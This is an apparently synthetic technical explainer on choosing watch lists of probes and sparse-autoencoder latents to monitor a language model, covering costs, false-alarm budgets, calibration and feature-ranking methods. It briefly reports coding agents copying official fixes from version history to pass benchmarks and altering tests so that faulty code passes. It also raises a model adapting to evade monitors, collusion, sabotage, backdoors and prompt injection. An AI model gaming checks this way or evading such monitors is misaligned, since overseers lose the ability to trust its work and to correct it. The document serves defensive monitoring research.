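# Choosing which internal features of an AI model to monitor when only a few can be watched

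## Internal features and the cost of watching them

A large language model produces text by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Companies that run these models have begun to monitor the numbers as well as the text, since the numbers may carry signs of a harmful request or a false answer that are hard to find in the words alone. But a modern model has hundreds of thousands of internal signals, often millions, and an overseer can check and respond to only some of them. The overseer therefore needs a watch list of signals to monitor. The choice depends first on what the signals are and what it takes to monitor each one.

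### Activations, neurons, probes and latents

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of d numbers, called activations, where d is the model's width. In models with around 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), d is typically 8,192.

The simplest thing to monitor is a neuron, a single unit of the network with one value per token, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes them poor indicators of any one concept. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as the likely reason. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature is therefore usually a direction in the activations, defined by d weights, w, and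 its strength on a token with activations x is the weighted sum w·x.

There are two common ways to find useful directions. One is to train a probe. Someone collects texts, labels them harmful or harmless, and fits w and an offset b so that w·x + b is high for the harmful ones. The probe's meaning, or at least its purpose, is known from the start, but training one requires labeled examples.

The other way is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to represent the activations using a few entries from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild them from those entries. The encoder computes f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), a list of M values, where M is much larger than d and σ sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder computes x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for having many non-zero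 values in f(x). Each dictionary entry is called a latent.

Latents have no names at first. An analyst can collect the texts that activate a latent most strongly and guess what they have in common. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) automated both the guess and its test in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. A language model writes an explanation of the latent, then uses that explanation to sort new passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't. The collection includes dictionaries of about 256,000 latents at three sites in every layer. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, so there are about 48 million latents to choose from.

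### From feature values to an alarm

A monitor computes the value of each watched feature on every token, combines those values into a score for each token, and combines the token scores into a score for the whole text. If that score exceeds a threshold τ, the system acts, for example by refusing the request or sending the case to a slower and better judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind built to catch requests for help with cyber-attacks. The simplest version raises an alarm when the average of w·x + b over all tokens exceeds τ.

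The method of combining a probe's scores across tokens greatly affects how many attacks it misses and how much harmless traffic it flags. Averaging over a long document dilutes the scores from a short harmful request, and the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks buried in long contexts. A linear probe scored by a rolling exponential average missed under 2% of them, but it also flagged 14% of ordinary long-context traffic and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A more elaborate probe, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3% of the long-context attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long-context traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an account of Anthropic's filter against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the score over 16 tokens during training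 so that a single spike does not cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

The procedure for latents is much the same. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) took the maximum of each latent over all tokens and fitted a linear classifier to a selection of latents. They kept 1,000 latents, roughly the best number, from a dictionary of 512,000 for a version of GPT-4o. For detecting harassment, ten latents gave competitive results when labelled examples were plentiful.

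### The selection problem

Let V be the set of n candidate features and k the budget, the largest number of features the watch list may contain. The problem is to choose

S ⊆ V with |S| ≤ k, so that F(S) is as large as possible.

F gives a score to a whole list. The score could be the AUROC of the best monitor one can build from S, meaning the probability that this monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. It could also be the share of bad cases that the monitor catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Trying every list is infeasible because there are more than 10^50 ways to pick ten latents out of 512,000.

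Features overlap, so how much each one adds to F depends on what else is on the list. Scoring features separately and taking the top k therefore risks selecting near-duplicates. McDougall and colleagues had this problem when they tried to initialize a multi-layer dictionary by combining latents from single-layer ones. Their method picked latents on different layers that represented roughly the same concept, so each time they chose a latent, they had to remove its near-duplicates to get good coverage.

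Engineers face the same problem when they place physical sensors. A building manager may be able to afford only five thermometers for eighty rooms, or a water company only a dozen contamination sensors for a network with thousands of junctions. The rooms or junctions are the candidates, and k is the number of instruments. For the water network, F might be the share of simulated contamination events that the sensors detect in time. Two sensors on neighbouring junctions give nearly the same readings, so how much the second adds depends on whether the first is installed. The algorithms developed for such cases apply to any F with the required mathematical properties, whether the candidates are junctions or latents.

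Unlike water, which flows the same way wherever the sensors are, a language model may adapt to monitoring. Training can favour versions of the model whose bad behaviour does not activate the watched features, and a capable model might work out something about how its overseers monitor it. The form of the monitor may also matter. Tillman and Mossing point out that asking the model a question ("does this passage contain violence?") could trigger collusion in a model disposed to it, while a probe on activations that the model computes anyway gives it no such cue.

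### What a latent costs

To compute one latent's value before σ, the monitor multiplies d activations by d weights and adds up the products. This takes about 2d operations, or 16,384 for d = 8,192. The model's forward pass, the computation it does for one token, takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 for 70 billion parameters, excluding a part that grows with the length of the text. Dividing the first count by the second gives the extra computation as a share of the forward pass.

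| Computed for each token | Operations | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent, or 1 single-layer linear probe | 1.6 × 10^4 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 latents | 1.6 × 10^7 | 0.012% |
| A 512,000-latent dictionary at one layer | 8.4 × 10^9 | 6% |
| Such a dictionary at each of 80 layers | 6.7 × 10^11 | 480% |

Computing only the latents on a list therefore takes almost no compute, whereas computing all of them takes a great deal. The figure in the second row is the same whether the thousand latents come from one layer or from eighty. Memory use follows the same pattern. At two bytes per weight, the encoder for a full dictionary at one layer takes up 8.4 gigabytes, while the encoder weights for 1,000 latents take up 16 megabytes.

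The saving in the second row requires latents that can be computed independently. In a TopK autoencoder, σ keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. To determine whether latent number 7 is among the 64 largest, the monitor has to compute all 512,000, which brings the overhead back up to 6%. A JumpReLU autoencoder instead gives each latent a threshold θ_i. The latent keeps its value z_i if z_i is above θ_i and becomes zero otherwise, regardless of the other latents.

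A TopK dictionary can still be used for monitoring. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs with K = 64, then swapped in JumpReLU with a single threshold for all latents, set so that 64 were active per token on average. Their classifiers did about as well on the raw values z_i, with no activation function. Someone training a dictionary from scratch could instead use JumpReLU training, which can fit a separate threshold for each latent, but the forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes the original training recipe as slow and difficult, with runs of around two billion tokens that look broken for most of their length.

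Figures from 2026 for production systems are consistent with the arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe across 46 layers of width 4,096 takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe needed so little computation that they could use every layer. Attacks got past the all-layer probe about 1.4% of the time, less often than they got past probes on fewer layers. In a trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier design, which ran a large classifier on every exchange. The larger classifier accounted for nearly all of the computation that the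 new system used.

Google's numbers are similar. Kramár and colleagues found their probes more than 10,000 times cheaper than using a language model for the same task. A probe that passes its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Both companies use probes on raw activations in these systems, so the figures measure the cost of computing a direction. They don't measure how well a list of latents would perform in the same role.

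### Limits other than arithmetic

For a list of a few thousand features, then, computation will rarely be what sets k. Other things run out sooner.

Monitoring an internal feature often requires labelled data first. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to write and label both attacks and harmless requests that resemble them, and Tillman and Mossing used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. Cunningham and colleagues instead trained their probe on the outputs of an existing classifier, which worked about as well as the labels from their synthetic data, and a quarter of their dataset was enough. But this only helps with harms that a classifier can already recognise. There may be no positive examples of behaviour that nobody has yet recorded, such as a model quietly sabotaging its assigned work.

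Someone must then check each feature. A latent labeled "fraud" may respond to the word rather than the act, and the automated test described above is only a first filter. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a latent's quality. If a careful human check takes half an hour (an assumption, and probably an underestimate), checking 1,000 latents takes 500 hours, and the company must repeat much of that work whenever it retrains the model.

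Storage limits the work done before deployment more than it limits the monitor itself. The activations of one token at one layer take 16 kilobytes at d = 8,192, so a billion tokens fill 16 terabytes, or 1.3 petabytes for 80 layers. Kramár and colleagues recommend keeping activations on disk, but they used only one layer. For probes that span many layers, Cunningham and colleagues recommend generating the activations afresh during training. When Kramár's team used texts of up to a million tokens, the activations no longer fitted into their processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as on short texts. Making the dictionaries requires far more storage. According to Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. An overseer who logs only the watched values avoids most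 of this storage, but would have to run the model again on the saved text to try out a new candidate feature on last month's traffic.

If the monitor is supposed to stop an answer and not merely report it, it has to reach a verdict while the model is still generating. Computing a few thousand weighted sums adds almost no delay, but running a second-stage language model does add some, which is another reason to send it few cases. Human reviewers' time is even scarcer. Sending them 5.5% of a million exchanges a day would mean 55,000 reviews, which is too many for a review team, though a classifier could handle them.

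### What the dictionary leaves out

The autoencoder does not reconstruct the activations perfectly. A watch list made up only of latents therefore misses the reconstruction error, x − x̂, for any choice of S, because even the full dictionary does not capture it.

Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial share of the variance in a model's activations unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) measured this share at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for dictionaries of different sizes W, and fitted it with the curve 0.186 + 2.708·W^(−0.317). The curve gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and if the trend holds, no dictionary will bring it below about 19%. Larger dictionaries also do badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so switching to a larger one is a poor way to capture what a smaller one misses.

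The evidence is mixed on whether the missing part matters for monitoring. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards). Probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, but probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ did significantly worse, which suggests that the dictionary had lost something relevant to the task. Tillman and Mossing found that classifiers built on latents beat probes on raw activations in most of their tests. However, their raw probes used only the last token of each passage, while the latent classifiers used every token. In two of four comparisons on unfamiliar kinds of text, the latent classifiers also did worse for a given level of performance on familiar text. The Google DeepMind result is the more direct test of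 what the reconstruction loses.

Explaining a high share of the variance doesn't show that an autoencoder has found most of the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in which they knew every true feature. Their autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Autoencoders may recover more from real activations, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare against, so an overseer has no grounds for assuming that the feature that matters is among those recovered.

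The practical remedy is to keep some places on the watch list for probes on raw activations, wherever labels exist to train them. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activations can predict about half of the error vector, so probes can detect at least part of what the dictionary omits. They also found that a single direction in the activations accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variance in the size of the error on each token. An overseer could therefore track roughly how badly the dictionary is doing on each token, and this would take up only one place on the list. Engels and colleagues did not test whether large errors are related to misbehaviour.

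## Deciding what must be caught and how many alarms are affordable

Every selection method searches for the watch list with the highest F, so a poorly chosen F gives a poor list even with a good algorithm. Before choosing a method, an overseer has to decide which behaviours the list must catch and how many false alarms the people and systems responding to them can handle.

### Known and unknown behaviours

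If the overseer can name a behaviour and collect examples of it, F can measure the share of those examples that the list catches. The name has to be precise. For example, "prompt injection" involves instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The overseer might want to know that the page contains such an instruction, or that the agent is about to obey it. A feature that responds to the instruction will fire even when the agent ignores it.

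Some behaviours have no recorded examples to train a probe on. *Watch the Weights* (2025), a study of monitoring fine-tuned models, also raises this problem. Language models that read transcripts can also miss behaviours that haven't been described to them. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, some agents searched a project's version history for the official fix and copied it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which described it as a routine step. The model identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

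Their tool, Hodoscope, starts without a list of bad behaviours. It groups agents' actions by similarity and shows a human reviewer the kinds of action that one model, or one version of a task, produces much more often than the others. It exposed a similar leak in another benchmark, Commit0, and after the maintainers closed the leak, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Since there are no labels to count, Zhong and colleagues measure how many actions a reviewer reads before finding a confirmed problem. On three test sets the averages were 1, 4 and 3, compared with 6, 91 and 29 when the actions were read in random order.

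Another approach is to flag departures from a trusted set of normal cases. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test how well trusted examples account for the model's output on a new input. Their method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with planted backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). However, it perturbs the model's weights rather than reading activations. Planted backdoors may also be easier to find than behaviours that arose on their own.

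Unusual cases are mostly harmless, so monitoring for them will raise many false alarms. The features used for this should have their own places on the watch list and their own alarm budget, or they will use up the budget for known harms. Harmful behaviours found this way can later be monitored as known harms. Zhong and colleagues expanded the prompts of weaker judge models with descriptions of behaviours they had found, which improved those judges' AUROC by up to 6.5 points.

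### The average or the worst case

Let D_j(S) be the share of cases of behaviour j that list S catches within the false-alarm budget. An overseer could maximise a weighted average of these shares, F(S) = Σ w_j·D_j(S), or the lowest share for any behaviour, F(S) = min_j D_j(S), and the two objectives can favour different lists.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show the conflict with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. They replaced some of the stored malicious prompts with ones resembling SAA, an attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of eleven other kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. If all twelve kinds count equally, the average rises from 72% to 75%. If they are weighted by frequency and SAA makes up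 only 1% of attacks, the average falls from 78% to 73%. An overseer maximising that weighted average would reject the change and leave SAA almost undetected. On Mistral, another model, the same replacement lowered detection of both SAA and the other attacks.

Weighting behaviours by frequency makes sense for common, mild harms. For severe harms, the worst case is a better guide, because an attacker who finds a gap will keep using it. But if no available feature detects one of the behaviours, the worst-case detection rate is zero for every list of features, so it cannot be used to rank them. A workable compromise is to set a minimum detection rate for each behaviour that some feature can detect, then choose the list with the highest average detection rate among those that meet every minimum. Worst-case objectives also need different selection algorithms.

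### What counts as one false alarm

Even if a monitor scores every token, a user whose answer stops halfway is interrupted only once, however many tokens crossed the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a harmless output as one false alarm if any step in it triggers an alarm. For an agent, the right unit for counting false alarms may be larger than a single output, since one task can involve many model calls and several retries.

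A monitor's false-alarm rate per task can be much higher than its rate per check. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate at each check. If the checks are independent, it flags 40% of harmless tasks with ten checks and 64% of those with twenty.

The overseer also has to multiply the false-alarm rate by the traffic. An industrial detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a 0.1% rate means about three false alarms a day and a 1% rate about 29. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared eleven such detectors at rates fixed in advance, to find what a control room could staff. For a company whose agents carry out 20,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate means about 200 false alarms. If two of the tasks are harmful and the monitor catches both, about one alarm in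 a hundred is real. The budget α should therefore be the number of false alarms that someone can deal with each day divided by the number of harmless units each day.

### How false alarms add up across a list

If each of k features independently raises an alarm on a share p of harmless cases, the probability that none does so on a given harmless case is (1 − p)^k. At least one feature therefore raises an alarm on a share 1 − (1 − p)^k of harmless cases. At p = 1%, this share is 9.6% for ten features and 63% for a hundred. Keeping it to 1% with a hundred features requires each feature to raise an alarm on no more than about 0.01% of harmless cases.

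Real features overlap. If all k alarm on exactly the same harmless cases, the list's rate is p. If no two ever alarm on the same case, the rate is kp, as long as that is below 100%. So without knowing the overlap, one can conclude only that

p ≤ false-alarm rate of the list ≤ min(1, kp).

If ten features each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases, the combined false alarm rate lies between 1% and 10%, and independence is close to the worst case. For a hundred such features, the combined rate could be between 1% and 100%. Near-duplicates keep the rate low but catch few additional bad cases. A varied list tends towards the upper end because its features alarm on different harmless cases, and an F that counts only the bad cases caught ignores these extra false alarms. The overseer can measure the combined rate directly by running the whole list on harmless cases and counting those on which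 at least one feature alarms.

### Separate thresholds or one combined score

The overseer can give each feature its own threshold or combine the features into one score with one threshold. For example, the overseer might monitor ten independent features, whose values on harmless cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and allow a total false alarm rate of 1%. Each method's detection rate depends on what the bad cases look like.

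| In a bad case | Caught by ten separate thresholds | Caught by a threshold on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features rise by 1 standard deviation | 17% | 80% |
| One feature rises by 4 standard deviations | 82% | 14% |

Summing the ten features works well when a behaviour affects many of them weakly, but if it strongly affects only one, noise in the other nine hides the effect.

*A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* presents the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the best score is the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x). The functions f₁ and f₀ are the probability densities of the feature values x in bad and harmless cases. No other rule catches more bad cases at the same false-alarm rate. In the table's top row, ranking cases by this ratio is the same as ranking them by the sum. In the bottom row, if any of the ten features could be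 the one that rises, the ratio depends mostly on the largest value. One score is therefore enough in principle, but the formula depends on the bad cases, and fitting it takes examples of them. When there are few examples, it is reasonable to put all features on a common scale and use the largest value.

When the probe passes an exchange on to the larger classifier, Anthropic's production filter adds their scores, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's a weight of 0.45. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either one alone.

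### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The threshold has to come from scores on harmless cases. Take m of them, drawn independently from the same distribution as the traffic the monitor will meet, and set the threshold at the highest score. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m scores fell in the lowest 1 − α of the distribution, and the probability of that is at most (1 − α)^m. To keep this risk to δ or less, the overseer needs (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − α) is negative, gives

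m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) derives this bound for classifiers in general. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 29 harmless units for a budget α of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

These are minimums. With 59 units, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, which may be too high to catch much. More data allow a lower threshold, so with 372 harmless requests, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score for a 5% false-alarm limit. Setting the threshold so that 5% of the calibration cases exceed it is not safe. When Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets, about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate above 5%.

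Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee that keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over possible calibration sets. By their formula, 19 harmless cases are enough for a 5% budget, but the overseer has only one calibration set, and the rate with that set may exceed the budget.

Under this bound, a combined score needs far fewer harmless cases than separate thresholds. A hundred separate thresholds at 0.01% each would need about 30,000, while one combined score at 1% needs 299. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one case. They must also resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on curated prompts flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

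### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that would raise more false alarms than anyone could handle. If every bad case scores higher than exactly 92% of harmless cases, the AUROC is 0.92, but a monitor that may flag only 5% of harmless cases catches none of the bad ones.

In practice, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks when few false alarms are allowed. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA attacks but caught 0.2% of them at a 5% false-alarm budget. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of them with 5.4% false alarms and all of them with 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues tested several detectors based on model internals. At a 1% budget, none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve kinds, though average AUROCs reached 0.962. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection from activations, uses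 AUROC as its main metric and leaves strict false-alarm limits to future work. AUROC is reasonable for testing whether activations separate lies from truth, but it is not enough for choosing a watch list.

Gao studied every step from probe to alarm in four settings, setting each threshold on calibration data with 95% confidence before applying it to the test data. The table gives the results for monitors that combine activations with features of the text.

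| What the monitor predicts | Unit | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | Caught at 5% / 10% budget | Actual false alarms at 5% / 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input is high-stakes | Input | 69 | 0.957 | 64% / 74% | 0.7% / 2.3% |
| The model will refuse | Request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% / 78% | 2.4% / 9.1% |
| An agent will obey an injected instruction (AgentDojo) | Case with ten attempts | 100 | 0.799 | 3% / 58% | 0% / 20.0% |
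| A web agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | Task template | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Another AgentDojo monitor, which used activations averaged over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. At the threshold locked for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at 10% it caught four. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so the thresholds set on the calibration data were too strict for the test cases. The other AgentDojo monitors' thresholds were too loose at the 10% budget. The monitor using the last token's activations raised false alarms on 18.7% of cases with a safe attempt, and the text-only and combined monitors on 20.0%. If calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%.

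The AgentDojo test had only 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40, so the test was labelled "support-insufficient". The monitor caught none of the 38, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The test also covered only one agent model and one kind of attack. In the web-agent setting, 23 harmless templates were too few to set a valid threshold for even a 10% false-alarm budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly declined to report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

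None of the four settings met Gao's target of 80% detection at both budgets. In an exploratory test, Gao also retrained the refusal monitor to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Someone choosing between these two versions by AUROC would have picked the original, which caught less at that budget. The technique is not a dependable fix, though, because a version aimed at the 5% budget made detection worse.

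### What activations can add to the text

Let O be everything visible when the monitor runs, including the system prompt and any tool results, and let A be the activations. A fixed model computes A from O, so A = f(O). Any alarm rule h(A) can therefore be written as a rule on the text, h(f(O)). If Y is the behaviour to be predicted, then I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means that A adds no information about Y once O is known. Gao calls this the information ceiling. The ceiling doesn't apply if the text monitor sees less than the model does, for example if it can't read the system prompt.

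The ceiling assumes that a reader of the text has unlimited computing power and could run the model to work out the activations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encryption to show why this assumption matters. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. The paper defines usable information as the improvement in prediction that a given family of predictors can achieve by seeing the data. Processing can increase usable information, though it cannot increase ordinary mutual information. The model's forward pass may therefore turn a pattern that is hard to find in the text into one that a linear probe can read.

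In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using a small fraction of the compute. In Gao's tests at the 5% budget, adding activations to a text monitor that used only word patterns raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 38% to 64%. For refusals, where the text monitor also had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, detection rose from 61% to 72%. On AgentDojo, adding activations did not help. An overseer should therefore test any watch list against a good text monitor that has access to the same material at the same moment.

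### The written specification

Gao ties every claim about a monitor to eight items: target, observability, identity, timing, unit, comparator, calibration and cost. Selecting a watch list also requires an objective and limits on false alarms and the number of features. The overseer should write all of this down before comparing lists, because it is easy to change the unit or the false-alarm limit afterwards to favour a preferred list. The example below covers known behaviours of a coding agent that handles 20,000 tasks a day.

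| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The agent alters tests so that faulty code passes, copies a solution from version history, or obeys an instruction planted in a file |
| Objective | Catch at least half the cases of each behaviour, then maximise the average |
| List size | At most k = 100 features |
| Timing | Before the agent's next action takes effect |
| Unit | One user task, including all steps and retries |
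| False-alarm budget | 1% of harmless tasks, or about 200 a day, all sent to a larger classifier |
| Calibration | At least 299 independent harmless tasks from recent traffic, none of them used to train probes or select features; no automatic alarms if there are fewer |
| Identity | No task, or close copy of one, in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets |
| Observability | The full conversation, system prompt, files read and tool results |
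| Comparator | A text classifier with the same information, timing and false-alarm budget |
| Cost | Added delay, computing cost, reviewers' time and harmless work interrupted |

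## Ranking features one at a time

The most common way to choose a watch list is to score each feature separately, without comparing one list with another. The overseer gathers bad and harmless cases, uses them to give every candidate feature a saliency score, keeps the k features with the highest scores, and fits a classifier to those k. This takes one score per candidate instead of a search through more than 10^50 lists. But the available scores measure different things, and the top features often differ from one score to another.

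### Four scores

Let v_j be the value of feature j on a whole text, for instance its maximum over all tokens. The simplest score is the difference in means:

s_j = |mean of v_j over bad cases − mean of v_j over harmless cases|.

This score rises when a feature fires more often or more strongly on bad cases. A feature with the value 10 in 5% of bad cases and 0 everywhere else scores 0.5. So does a feature that averages 1.5 on bad cases and 1.0 on harmless ones, though it may be too noisy to use as an alarm. Dividing each score by the feature's standard deviation makes the scores easier to compare.

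With so many candidates, some will score well by luck. Even if none of 512,000 latents were related to the behaviour, and their differences were independent and roughly normal, the largest would be nearly five standard errors from zero. The overseer should therefore test the chosen features on cases that weren't used to choose them.

Another way to score features is to put all the candidates on a common scale and fit one logistic regression to them together, usually with a penalty proportional to Σ|w_j| that sets most of the weights to zero. Feature j's score is |w_j|, the absolute value of its weight. This score depends on which other features are in the regression. If two features are nearly identical, the penalised regression may put most of the weight on one of them, and which one may be a matter of chance.

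Both scores use only feature values and labels. Attribution also uses the model's later layers, to estimate how much a feature contributed to a particular output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, derive it from a removal experiment. Let L be the model's log-loss on a completion, which is high when the model considers the completion unlikely. Let x_t be the activations at token t, x̄ their average over many texts, and d_i the decoder direction of latent i. To remove the latent's contribution, replace x_t·d_i with its typical value, x̄·d_i. If g_t is the gradient of L with respect to x_t, the loss changes by approximately

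δ_i,t = −(g_t·d_i)((x_t − x̄)·d_i).

A large positive value means the completion would be less likely without the latent. The gradient alone would pick out latents that could produce the completion if someone increased their activation. Multiplying by the activation restricts the score to latents that were active at the time.

The fourth score, the measured effect, is the actual change in L when an overseer makes the replacement and runs the model again. The overseer can also amplify the feature, which is called steering, and have a judge grade the new completions.

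| Score | Computation for n features and m cases | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | m forward passes | The feature's average value differs between bad and harmless cases |
| Probe coefficient | m forward passes, then fitting a classifier with n inputs | The feature helps to predict the label alongside the others |
| Attribution | m forward and m backward passes | By a first-order estimate, the output would be less likely without the feature |
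| Measured effect | About n × m forward passes | Changing the feature did change the output |

Measuring the effect of each of two million latents on 300 completions would take 600 million forward passes, while attribution needs 300 forward and 300 backward passes. So in practice, an overseer measures effects only for a shortlist of latents.

Attribution is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the latent's actual and typical values. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this approximation on four pairs of models and SAEs. When they set single latents to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of the cases that had any effect. When they steered by a latent's highest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the latents they had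 selected, and this rose to 65–74% when they steered by five times that amount.

Tracing one latent's effect on latents in a later layer also requires assuming that the same later latents stay active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that setting one latent to zero changed which later latents were active in 74–89% of cases on public TopK dictionaries. The formula above avoids this problem because it relates each latent directly to the model's output.

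### Why the rankings disagree

Suppose two features always have the same value, but the model's later layers use only one of them. Both features have the same difference in means and the same correlation with the output, and a probe on either one works equally well. Yet the output changes only if an intervention changes the feature that the later layers use. Guo and colleagues use this example. They also prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a new direction, no statistic computed from the natural activations and outputs can determine its effect in general, because natural texts only show how the model responds to the activations that those texts produce.

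They also give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical measure of importance had selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero raised the probability to 0.353, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

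Their comparison on held-out prompts is better evidence. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they selected up to ten latents by each method and set them all to zero. Zeroing the latents selected by attribution changed the output more than zeroing those selected by correlation or probe coefficient did in all 28 combinations, and more than zeroing those selected by difference in means did in 24.

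Probe coefficients predicted the effects of single latents particularly poorly, getting the direction right in only 17–35% of cases. The figure is this low partly because the probe read only the last token, where many of the latents never fired, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Probes on activations averaged over the prompt mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16–54% of latents, depending on the model and the kind of average.

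Measured effects can understate a feature's importance. If either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, so both may score near zero. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) removed single neurons that were good indicators of facts about people, such as their occupation, and saw very little effect on the model's answers. They suggest that other neurons may have duplicated the information, or that the model had computed the fact earlier.

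### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure separately how closely a latent follows the input and how strongly it drives the output. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into token predictions, which gives the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among those 20.

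For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They then take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|)·p.

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it.

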